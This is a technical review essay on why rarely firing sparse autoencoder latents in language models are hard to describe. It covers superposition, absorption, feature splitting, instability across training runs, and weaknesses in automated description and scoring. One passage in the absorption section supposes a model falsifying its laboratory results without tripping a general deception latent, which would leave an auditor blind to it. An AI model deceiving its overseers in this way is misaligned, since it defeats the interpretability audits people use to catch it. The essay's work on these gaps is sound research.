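Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mix of text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. They say they couldn't tell which of the two mattered. If Sonnet learned a concept poorly, or never gave it a separate direction, training a bigger dictionary on more text wouldn't produce a feature for it. Sonnet's ability to list the London boroughs only partly rules this out, because it shows that Sonnet has learned their names but not that each has its own direction in the layer the team studied.

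SynthSAEBench separates the two kinds of rarity because its features are built in rather than learned by a model. When the rare features are active, they are nearly as strong as the common ones, with average strengths running from 5 down to 4. Ordinary SAEs still missed many of them. Rarity in the SAE's data can therefore be enough to cause failure, at least when the features really are separate directions.

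For language models, the best evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the SAE's training data. Adding text about biological weapons gave the Sonnet dictionary more specific latents. The physics experiment is better controlled, because both dictionaries started from the same weights and differed in whether they were trained further on selected or general text. In both cases the model already represented something that the original dictionary had left out. We can't tell from either experiment how many of the missing boroughs would appear with enough text about London.

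## The view that rarely firing units do not stand for one thing

More text about a topic helps only if a latent has one definite thing to learn. Bricken and colleagues doubted that the rarest latents in their dictionaries did, and suspected that these latents were by-products of training. If they were right, an explainer could read every passage on which such a latent fires and still be unable to explain it, because the latent responds to several unrelated things or to an arbitrary fragment of one.

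One argument for this view is that the language model may store rare features so close together that a latent cannot easily separate them. The other is that SAE training can produce latents that match none of the model's features, even when those features are well separated.

### Why rare features share directions

Storing a feature helps a model only on tokens where the feature is present, so the benefit is proportional to *p*, the share of tokens that contain it. Two features that share a direction interfere most seriously when both are present. If each occurs independently on a share *p* of tokens, both are present on a share *p*², which is far smaller than *p* when the features are rare.

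Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, have to fit into a single number *h*. The model can store them with opposite signs and read them back with a ReLU:

$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \hat f_1 = \max(0, h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \max(0, -h)$$

This is exactly right when neither feature or only one is present. When both are, they cancel, *h* is zero and the readout wrongly reports both as absent. That makes two errors on a share *p*² of tokens. The alternative is to store only the first feature and always report the second as absent, which makes one error on a share *p* of tokens. The expected errors per token are

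$$\text{sharing: } 2p^2 \qquad\qquad \text{dropping one feature: } p$$

For *p* = 0.01, sharing causes 0.0002 errors per token and dropping causes 0.01, which is 50 times as many. Over a million tokens, that is 200 errors against 10,000. At *p* = 0.5 the two error rates are equal, and at *p* = 0.0001 dropping causes 5,000 times as many errors as sharing. A model with too few dimensions for its features therefore makes fewer errors if it packs the rare ones together and gives the common ones more room.

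The figure *p*² applies only to independent features. If both features are present on a share *q* of tokens, the loss from sharing is 2*q*, which is smaller than the loss from dropping one feature only when *q* is below *p*/2. Sharing is therefore ideal for features that never occur together and a poor choice for rare features that usually do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what individual neurons encode, gives the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" as an example of two features that cannot coincide. It also describes a hypothetical model in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Context already distinguishes the two kinds of text, so the ambiguity does the model no harm. But a person would need two unrelated descriptions to explain any one of those neurons.

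Interference also occurs when only one of the two features is present, because the readout for the absent one may pick up a weak signal. This happens as often as the gain does, on a share of tokens proportional to *p*. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, this interference matters less because a nonlinear function can easily filter out a weak signal, whereas detecting that a strong signal comes from two features at once is much harder.

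The argument shows that rare features are likely to overlap, but overlap doesn't make them less real. With *p* = 0.01, the ReLU readout in the example recovers 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are. An SAE's encoder also has a nonlinearity, so it could in principle separate the two features.

Whether each unit of a trained network ends up standing for one feature depends partly on chance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes small networks with 1,024 neurons, trained to recover 512 features that had been compressed into 64 dimensions. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some consisted mostly of polysemantic neurons, while in another, 503 of the features had exactly one dedicated neuron each. When the features' frequencies followed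 a power law, the number of dedicated neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, because the rare features took a long time to learn and barely affected the loss. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a rare feature has its own neuron.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

The very rarely firing latents in Nanda's 2023 replication are the best candidates for latents with nothing to describe. They made up over half of his dictionary, and nearly all of them shared one encoder direction, though their decoder directions varied widely. Removing them lowered a score for how well the dictionary could replace the original activations only from 92% to 91%. Nanda looked for a meaning in the shared direction and mostly failed to find one.

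He then trained a second dictionary from a different random start and found a cluster with nearly the same direction. So a direction can recur across runs even when no one can say what it means. When he forced a new dictionary to avoid that direction, it developed another cluster around a different direction.

One possible explanation is that these latents were dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a latent that contributes nothing to fire less and less, and the cluster would be latents partway through that decline. But Nanda also observed that the cluster drifted towards higher firing rates late in training, which fits poorly with this explanation.

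Training methods have changed since then. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes a now-standard recipe that includes the two measures against dead latents mentioned earlier. It also uses TopK, so the loss doesn't penalise latents for firing strongly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only a few latents at the rare end of the range in a TopK dictionary of 32,768. Training an SAE therefore doesn't inevitably produce a cluster containing half the dictionary, and Nanda's result is weak evidence about the rare latents in newer dictionaries. But keeping a latent alive doesn't guarantee that it represents anything.

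### Splitting

A feature splits when several latents divide up its cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Gemma Scope dictionary, which has one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Each fires less often than a single latent for the letter would, but both are easy to describe.

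Other splits follow no such logic. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity weight up to about 7. So the SAE objective can favour splitting a feature into pieces that match nothing in the data. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a simple two-valued property, related to a name's position in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. An explainer given one of these latents would be looking for a pattern that exists only across the group.

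*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related pattern called sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount. The paper suggests that measures against dead latents may encourage sharding, because shards keep more of the dictionary in use without increasing the number of latents active at once. If so, newer training methods may have replaced some dead latents with redundant ones.

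### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S". It detects such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, and it fires strongly enough to add about as much of that direction as the general latent would have. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

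The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. In the researchers' toy model, a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, never without the general one. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular and of length 1. If each has its own latent, two latents fire on 5% of inputs and one fires on another 20%. With the loss given earlier, and leaving out the weight λ, the average penalty is

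$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.30$$

Now suppose the specific latent's decoder vector is the sum of both directions. It can rebuild the activation alone, so the general latent can stay silent whenever the specific feature is present. The combined vector has length √2, and the penalty falls to

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{2} + 0.20 \times 1 \approx 0.27$$

Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, so the second has the lower loss. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this data learned it.

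Absorption makes both latents hard to describe correctly. "Starts with S" is inaccurate for the general latent, which doesn't fire on "short". Describing the specific latent as "the word 'short'" omits the starts-with-S information it also adds to the reconstruction. Examples of the specific latent firing wouldn't reveal this omission, since they would all contain "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, whose latents fire most rarely. Average rates reached about 35% of the tokens that a probe classified correctly. The researchers consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where one absorbing latent clearly dominates. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimated false-positive rate.

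These measurements all concern first letters. Chanin and colleagues mention deception as a case where such gaps would matter, but they did not test it, so applying the findings to deception is an inference. Suppose a dictionary has a general "deception" latent and a narrower one for falsified laboratory records. Falsifying a record is always deceptive, just as "short" always starts with S. The penalty then favours a solution in which the narrow latent supplies the deception component and the general latent does not fire on those records. An auditor could check the general latent on lies and scams, find that it works, and then miss a model falsifying its results.

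This danger is limited in two ways. In the calculation above, the saving is proportional to how often the specific case occurs, so the pressure towards absorption weakens as the case gets rarer. Absorption also requires a specific latent to take over, and a setting far too rare to meet the dictionary's frequency threshold probably wouldn't have one. The settings most at risk would be common enough in the SAE's training data to have their own latent but too unusual for an auditor to think of testing.

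### Mixing

An SAE can also merge features that tend to occur together, or push apart features that don't. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to allowing too few active latents. In its simplest example, five features are each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five features. With an average of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct solution even though training began there. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction, which let the SAE partly reconstruct the first feature without activating a separate latent for it.

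When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the four latents took on a negative amount of the first feature instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might likewise contain a small negative component of Harry Potter. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, they trained an SAE with only five active latents. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so choosing SAEs by reconstruction would mean rejecting the correct one. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents.

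Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent is a mistake only if the model keeps the features separate. If the model also merges features that usually occur together, the latent describes the model correctly.

Mixing is poor evidence that rare latents in particular are incoherent. In the 50-feature test, it did the most damage to latents for the most frequent features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports something similar for real dictionaries. It sampled over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs and ranked them by dominance, the average share of total activation that a latent contributes. A judge saw only a latent's description and had to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fired on them, which random guessing gets right a sixth of the time. The judge succeeded on 61.8% of trials for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but if the minor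 latents were mostly meaningless, the judge should have done worse on them. The gap persisted when the researchers compared latents with similar firing rates, so it isn't just an effect of frequency.

### Which latents come back when training is repeated

If a latent corresponds to something definite in the model, a second SAE trained on the same data should find it too. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (identical directions score 1).

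Only 42% of latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Smaller dictionaries are much more stable. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents, in which 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% across five runs with 15 latents, but those latents represented whole sentences instead of tokens.

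Paulo and Belrose's results by firing rate are mixed. The latents that fired most often were shared with all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often were shared with none. Between these extremes the pattern reversed, and many unshared latents fired more often than latents shared with all eight. Barez and colleagues give a simpler summary, that frequent, clear features tend to be stable while rare ones vary. Song and colleagues found that similarity rose steadily with firing rate in the same model, perhaps because they averaged it within broad frequency groups, whereas Paulo and Belrose applied a cutoff to each latent. In both studies, the rarest latents were the least consistent across SAEs.

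Instability might mean only that there is more than one good way to divide up the same information, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports much the same pattern for unstable latents. Individually they rarely reappeared in another run, but as a group they occupied a smaller region of activation space that did. In a toy model with known features, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features inside it. According to Shi and colleagues, the unstable latents in this study mostly fired rarely, on superficial features of the text, and individually had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions.

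A more moderate version of the view is that the unstable latents carry real information, but no single latent stands for a definite part of it. A description written for a latent in one run may not match any latent in the next.

### When two dictionaries can be expected to agree

Nelson and colleagues ask when separate training runs are guaranteed to give matching results. They call an SAE identifiable if runs on unlimited data from the same source produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latent values on each input, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

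Even with the same dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on some inputs. This has been proved for some dictionaries, and it can happen when several combinations of overlapping directions add up to about the same activation. On Pythia-160M, the dictionaries of ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs, but only about 40% of the latents active on an input in either run were active in both. A latent could therefore reappear with nearly the same direction, fire on different text and get a different description.

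They also prove that near-agreement follows if reconstruction is good enough, the directions active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The last condition is harder to check for rare latents, because a latent that fires 100 times in a training run appears in at most 100 combinations, far too few to show which other latents it can occur without.

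Their attempts to meet these conditions worked better on artificial data than on a language model. An SAE with signed latents, a penalty on overlapping directions and a multi-step encoder raised agreement about active latents from 11% to 99.7% on the simpler of two artificial datasets. On the language model, Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error, but agreement was 37.5%, slightly lower than for an ordinary SAE. Signed latents alone gave the best agreement, 63%.

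A latent can be identifiable in this sense without matching a feature of the model. If every run absorbed "starts with S" into "short" in the same way, the latents would be the same across runs, but the general "starts with S" latent would still fail to fire on "short".

### Latents found once but described well

Paulo and Belrose had descriptions written and scored for every latent in two of their SAEs, and many latents that appeared in only one run scored well. The average detection score was 0.72, and latents found in more of the runs scored higher on average. One latent that appeared in only one run responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The most similar latent in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their contrast, so the examples show that well-described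 unshared latents exist but not how common those latents are.

The model may have more features than the dictionary has room for, with each run finding a different selection. This is a likelier explanation for a latent like this than an accident of training. If so, instability is a sign that the dictionary is incomplete, as the shortage view predicts.

The Supreme Court latent responds to something recognisable, but that doesn't prove the model treats it as a unit. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an older language model. They found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Detection scores are a stricter test, because they test descriptions on new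 passages. Even so, the survey reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Telling a mixed latent from a rarely seen one

A latent that responds to two unrelated things can get a respectable score even if its description covers only one of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. Suppose the two are equally common and the description mentions only Socrates. In a balanced detection test, a perfect judge would classify about half of the firing passages and all of the silent ones correctly, for a score of 0.75. That is slightly above the average in Paulo and Belrose's study.

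With few examples, the second meaning may never come up. If it accounts for a share *s* of a latent's firings, the chance of missing it in *n* independent examples is

$$(1-s)^n$$

If one of a latent's meanings accounts for 20% of its firings, a sample of ten firings will include no example of that meaning about 11% of the time. If the meaning accounts for only 5% of firings, it takes 59 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Collecting that many requires about 590 million tokens of text when the latent fires once in ten million tokens. A rare latent can therefore look coherent because nobody has seen its other meaning. It can also look incoherent because a handful of examples isn't enough to show what its firings have in common.

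Several observations could separate these cases. The following predictions are inferences from the mechanisms above.

| Observation | If the latent is coherent but seldom seen | If it mixes unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| Many more examples of it firing | They keep fitting one theme, and the description improves | They fall into unrelated groups |
| New training runs with more relevant text | Its direction returns more reliably | Its parts appear as separate latents, or the same mixture returns |
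| A wider dictionary | It survives or divides into related cases | It divides into latents with unrelated meanings |
| Adding its direction to the model's activations | The effects on the output fit one theme | The effects fit several |

None of these is decisive alone. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes a polysemantic neuron, which might respond to dice and poetry, from a neuron whose single meaning has several facets, such as one that responds to knives, forks and spoons. It describes this distinction as subjective. Wider dictionaries can also split a latent for no good reason, as the two-cluster experiment showed. A latent that is one arbitrary axis of a stable region might fail every test in the first column even though it is not a mixture, so it helps to check whether the surrounding region also returns.

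Paulo and Belrose have partial results for two of these tests. Longer training made their SAEs agree more, which suggests that at least some unstable latents were coherent but needed more examples. Widening the dictionary made the SAEs agree less, which is consistent with both views, because a wider dictionary leaves fewer examples for each latent and allows more ways to divide up the same information.

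## The view that the describing method is at fault

One latent in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B fires on film titles that contain the word "Hates". GPT-5 was given passages that activate the latent and described it as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produced the film-title description by another method, then had a language model write text to fit each description. A sentence about an analyst who checks the figures and signs the report contains several such verbs but did not activate the latent. A list of invented titles, including "The Dog Hates Mondays", produced an activation about four times the highest previously recorded.

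The film-title latent has a definite meaning that a short phrase can express, so it shows that the usual procedure can fail on a coherent latent. If many rarely firing latents are like it, more training text and a cleaner dictionary won't make them easier to understand. Researchers would instead need better ways to find examples, write descriptions and score them. Whether the usual procedure fails more often on rare latents depends on where its errors come from.

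### Too few examples

A latent that fires once in a million tokens fires on average ten times in a scan of 10 million, but the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues needs 140 examples. Collecting 140 takes 140 million tokens on average, or about 160 million for a 95% chance of success if the firings are independent. In practice, firings cluster because a passage about a rare subject tends to mention it more than once. If they came in bursts of five, a scan of 10 million tokens would contain two such passages on average, and about 14% of scans would contain none. Two passages about Scottish lighthouses would not give an explainer enough evidence to determine whether the latent responds to lighthouses, Scotland or shipwrecks.

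Other studies need fewer examples but often scan less text. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Requiring ten examples per latent reduced the number of latents they could evaluate on Apertus-8B, an open model, by 51%. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) required 15 examples from 2 million tokens. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gave its explainer 16 passages from a scan of 10 million tokens and its judge 20 from a separate scan of 16 million.

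| Study | Tokens scanned | Examples per latent | Firing rate that yields them on average | Expected firings at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 140 | 1 in 71,000 | 10 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 320,000 | 10 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.3 |
| Tian and colleagues | 2 million | 15 | 1 in 133,000 | 2 |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, explainer | 10 million | 16 | 1 in 625,000 | 10 |
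| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, judge | 16 million | 20 | 1 in 800,000 | 16 |

The thresholds in the fourth column rest on the assumption that each firing comes from a different passage, so the true thresholds are higher. A latent that fires at a rate of one in a million is below the threshold in every row. Average scores from studies like these are therefore based mostly on latents that fire much more often.

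### Short excerpts and strong firings

Explainers usually read short excerpts, which can leave out the text a latent responds to. Tian and colleagues cut each excerpt to ten tokens on either side of the firing token, ran the shortened text through the model again, and dropped any latent that fired on fewer than 90% of its own excerpts. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, this removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. Many latents evidently depend on text more than ten tokens back. Some may instead have been dropped because the cut moved the firing token near the start of the text, where Tian and colleagues found that latents fire less reliably.

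The strongest firings can be misleading too. In the study by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the explainer received the 16 passages on which a latent fired most strongly, and the judge was tested on passages from the whole range of strengths. It recognised 71% of them overall but only 37% of those in the weakest quarter of the range. This problem should matter less for the rarest latents, because when a scan finds only ten firings, the explainer receives all of them, including the weakest.

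A description also loses information that the examples contain. Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new text resembling a latent's examples. In early trials, they added an automatically generated description of the latent to the prompt, and the new text became less likely to activate the latent. They attributed this to the descriptions being too general.

### Scores based on a few passages

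The score itself becomes unreliable when few firing passages are available. Suppose a description would let the judge recognise 70% of all the passages on which a latent fires. With *n* test passages, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

which is about 0.05 for 100 passages, 0.10 for 20 and 0.20 for five.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers draw different examples from the same corpus. They used the intraclass correlation, which compares the stable differences between latents with the changes in each latent's own score:

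$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean every latent kept its score. For detection, the value was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, so nearly all the variation came from the draw. The ten best latents on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Changing the explainer mattered much less, with values of 0.75 and 0.85. Low values can also arise when latents hardly differ in quality, but a single score is still weak evidence about a latent. Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Comparing a group of rare latents with a group of common ones can therefore be informative even when the individual scores are not.

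The silent passages in the test cause a different error, which makes descriptions of rare latents look too good. In an example from He and colleagues, a latent responds to the programming language Dart. Its public description was about coding and web development in general, and text written to fit that description did not activate it. The description could still score well on a detection test. If 2% of randomly chosen passages contain code, the judge would accept all 100 firing passages and wrongly accept about two of the 100 silent ones, for a score of 0.99. The rarer the broad topic, the less likely a random sample is to reveal the mistake. De Schamphelaere and colleagues guarded against this by making half of their silent passages near misses, where the latent was somewhat active but below its threshold.

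### Matching text that leaves a latent silent

Detection tests mostly measure whether a description fits the text that activates a latent. A sensitivity test starts with text that fits the description and measures how often the latent activates.

Anthropic's July 2024 notes describe one such test, for four latents that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated their relevance from 0 to 10. The team kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the latent fired anywhere in them. They couldn't run this test for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was too rare despite being world-famous.

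The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. One snippet explained why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system. Claude rated it 10 for neuroscience, but the brain-science latent did not fire on any of its tokens. The three latents ranked among the most responsive 0.1 to 10% of the dictionary, but other latents responded more. For tourist attractions, a latent that responds to accounts of an attraction's history fired on every snippet rated 9 or above. For transit infrastructure, the team found the most responsive latent hard to interpret.

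When a latent doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the problem could be the label or the latent. The label "brain sciences" may be too broad, or the latent may miss some examples of the concept it detects. To remove the label from the test, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples of a latent firing, with no description, and asked for new texts that shared whatever the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. They measured sensitivity as the share of ten new texts on which the latent fired.

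They sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most were highly sensitive. But of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated texts, 23 on a fifth or fewer, and eight on none. Three of those eight may be false alarms, because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the latent. To check that the generated texts fitted, annotators compared some of them with real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of real passages that had activated one.

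A better explainer might not help with those 82 latents, about 6% of the well-described ones. The latents may have gaps, such as those absorption would produce, or they may respond to a property that human readers don't notice. In either case, an auditor who relied on the high description score would have no warning.

Sensitivity barely varied with how often a latent fired. The correlation was −0.06, so rarer latents were, if anything, very slightly more sensitive, although the test excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. Sensitivity varied more clearly with dictionary width, falling from an average of between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000 to between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1 million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every dictionary had the same distribution of firing rates.

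### Explainers that learn from the latent's response

The film-title description came from an explainer, a language model that He and colleagues trained to take a latent's direction as input instead of a set of passages. They inserted the direction into the model's activations at a placeholder in its prompt. They first trained the explainer to imitate public descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. The explainer then wrote several candidate descriptions for each latent in a new set. Another model wrote texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score was the latent's strongest firing on any of those texts. He and colleagues then trained the explainer for two more rounds to favor high-scoring descriptions over plausible ones that scored lower.

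On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how often text written from a latent's description activated that latent. Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 34%. Descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from ordinary examples scored 56%, and the new explainer's scored 58%. The latents were the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from the describing method, mostly from using a stronger model. Scores were much lower on the later of two layers of Gemma 2 27B, at 16%, 19% and 27% respectively.

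These results support the view that latents are often sound but poorly described, though they don't separate rare latents from common ones. The training also skips any latent for which no candidate description produces a strong enough firing, so the explainer is never trained on the latents that are hardest for it to describe. A candidate's score depends on its single best text, so a description that covers only one of the things a latent responds to can score highest.

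Another way around the shortage of examples is to test text on the latent directly. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent called DAFI that tests short strings of tokens instead of scanning a corpus. Its descriptions of what activates a latent scored about as well as descriptions based on corpus examples. Such a method should depend less on how often a latent fires in ordinary text, but short strings are unlikely to activate a latent that fires only after a long stretch of text.

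### Descriptions of rare latents from corpus text

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared rare and common latents. They trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and studied 512 of the latents, 128 in each of four bands of firing rate. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a description of each latent from 16 corpus passages and then acted as the judge.

The average detection score was 0.774 in the rarest band and 0.810 overall, which implies about 0.82 for the other three bands together. So when the explainer had examples to read, it described the rarest latents almost as well as the rest. That would be hard to explain if most rare latents responded to nothing in particular. But some rare latents could still mix meanings, because a description covering only one of two equally common meanings could also score about 0.75.

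The exact size of the gap is uncertain. When the researchers scored the same descriptions on a second draw of test passages, the rarest band's average fell to 0.710 while the other three stayed at about 0.82, which widened the gap from about 0.05 to about 0.11. The second draw had no firing passages for 29 of the 128 rarest latents, so the band's two averages cover different latents. The overall average changed by only 0.013 between draws and by 0.001 when the judge rescored the first draw, so most of the noise was in the rarest band.

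### Writing text from a direction

The same researchers also tested whether rare latents are hard to interpret only because examples are scarce, by training a model to write its own examples.

The generator began as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction, inserted into its activations at a placeholder token, and writes a short text *x*. The researchers run this text through the original model and find the token whose activation at layer 42 points most nearly in the requested direction:

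$$s(\mathbf{e}, x) = \max_t \cos\left(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{h}_t(x)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the requested direction and $\mathbf{h}_t(x)$ is the activation at token *t*. The generator first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and matching texts, half of them from a dictionary of about 2 million latents. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for high-scoring texts.

The score is closely related to whether a latent fires. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the latent's encoder direction and *c* its offset, the latent's value before the threshold is

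$$\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t + c = |\mathbf{e}|\,|\mathbf{h}_t|\cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{h}_t) + c$$

so text that matches the direction closely enough will activate the latent. Anyone with the model can check this by running the text through it, without trusting a judge or a written explanation.

The generator worked well on many kinds of direction, including some not used in its training. For example, a judge shown the generator's output could identify the concept behind 96% of a set of directions built from labelled text, compared with 61% when shown corpus passages instead. The 512 latents were also not used in training, since they came from a different dictionary.

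| | Rarest band | Second | Third | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generated text activates the latent | 50% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| At least one of 8 does | 62% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| At least one of 64 does | 76% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Typical strength of the best of 8, as a share of the strongest corpus firing | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The generator failed most often on the rarest latents. In a larger random sample of 1,998 latents from the same dictionary, it activated 42% of the rarest tenth and 74% of the next tenth with eight attempts. It activated 91% to 98% of each remaining tenth. Overall, it missed 11.6% of the sample.

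The texts that failed were usually fluent and close to the right subject. A reader could easily mistake them for good examples, but running them through the model shows that the latent does not activate.

Descriptions based on generated text were worse than those based on corpus text in every band. Their detection scores averaged 0.680 overall, compared with 0.810 for corpus-based descriptions, and 0.612 in the rarest band. With these descriptions, the judge rejected 99% of the passages where the latent was silent but recognised only 38% of those where it fired, so the descriptions were accurate but too narrow. For example, one latent responds to reports of scientific findings in general, but the generated texts kept repeating that an analysis had identified dozens of known compounds, and the explainer described that template instead. That description scored 0.62, compared with 0.88 for the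 one based on corpus passages. Choosing the most varied 16 of the 64 generated texts raised the overall average only to about 0.69.

### Why the authors reject a shortage of examples

The generator missed 231 latents in the larger sample, although plenty of text activates them. In a scan of 60.8 million tokens, these latents fired a median of 2,760 times, or about once in 22,000 tokens. At that rate, a 10-million-token scan would contain roughly 450 firings of a typical latent, more than three times what the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues requires. Their strongest firings were typically 8.6 times the threshold.

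A second experiment confirmed that a model can write such text when given examples. The researchers showed a language model 16 corpus passages for each latent, but not the direction, and asked it for new text. In the rarest band, at least one of eight attempts activated the latent 84.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the generator on the same latents. The two were nearly equal in the other bands. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that the generator lacks a way to recover the right text from the direction.

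Part of the difference may come from how varied the texts are. Averaged over all bands, a single text from either source activated its latent about 83% of the time, and the language model did better over eight attempts only because its texts differed more from each other. But variety can't explain the whole difference, since the generator reached only 76% in the rarest band even with 64 attempts.

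The experiment rules out a shortage of examples only for latents like these. A latent that fires once in a million tokens is about 45 times rarer than the typical latent that failed here, and a scan of 10 million tokens would contain too few examples of it. The result also doesn't show whether the SAE had enough data to learn its rarest latents well.

### Latents that depend on position and structure

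The researchers sorted the larger sample by what each latent's corpus passages had in common. The kinds of latent that failed suggest what information the direction leaves out.

| What the latent responds to | Latents | Share the generator missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace in a particular position | 37 | 57% |
| Repetition of earlier text | 44 | 41% |
| Digits in a particular format | 47 | 40% |
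| Punctuation in a particular position | 104 | 18% |
| None of the kinds tested | 1,588 | 8% |

Latents were harder to describe when they depended on where a token stood or what came before it. Firing on a punctuation mark, digit or space did not in itself make a latent harder to describe. The generator missed 10.6% of latents that fired most strongly on such tokens and 11.7% of the others. A separate labelling of the latents showed a similar pattern. The generator missed 38% of latents for templates, 34% for copied text and 25% for lists and tables, but only 4.5% of latents for particular words and 1.6% for topics.

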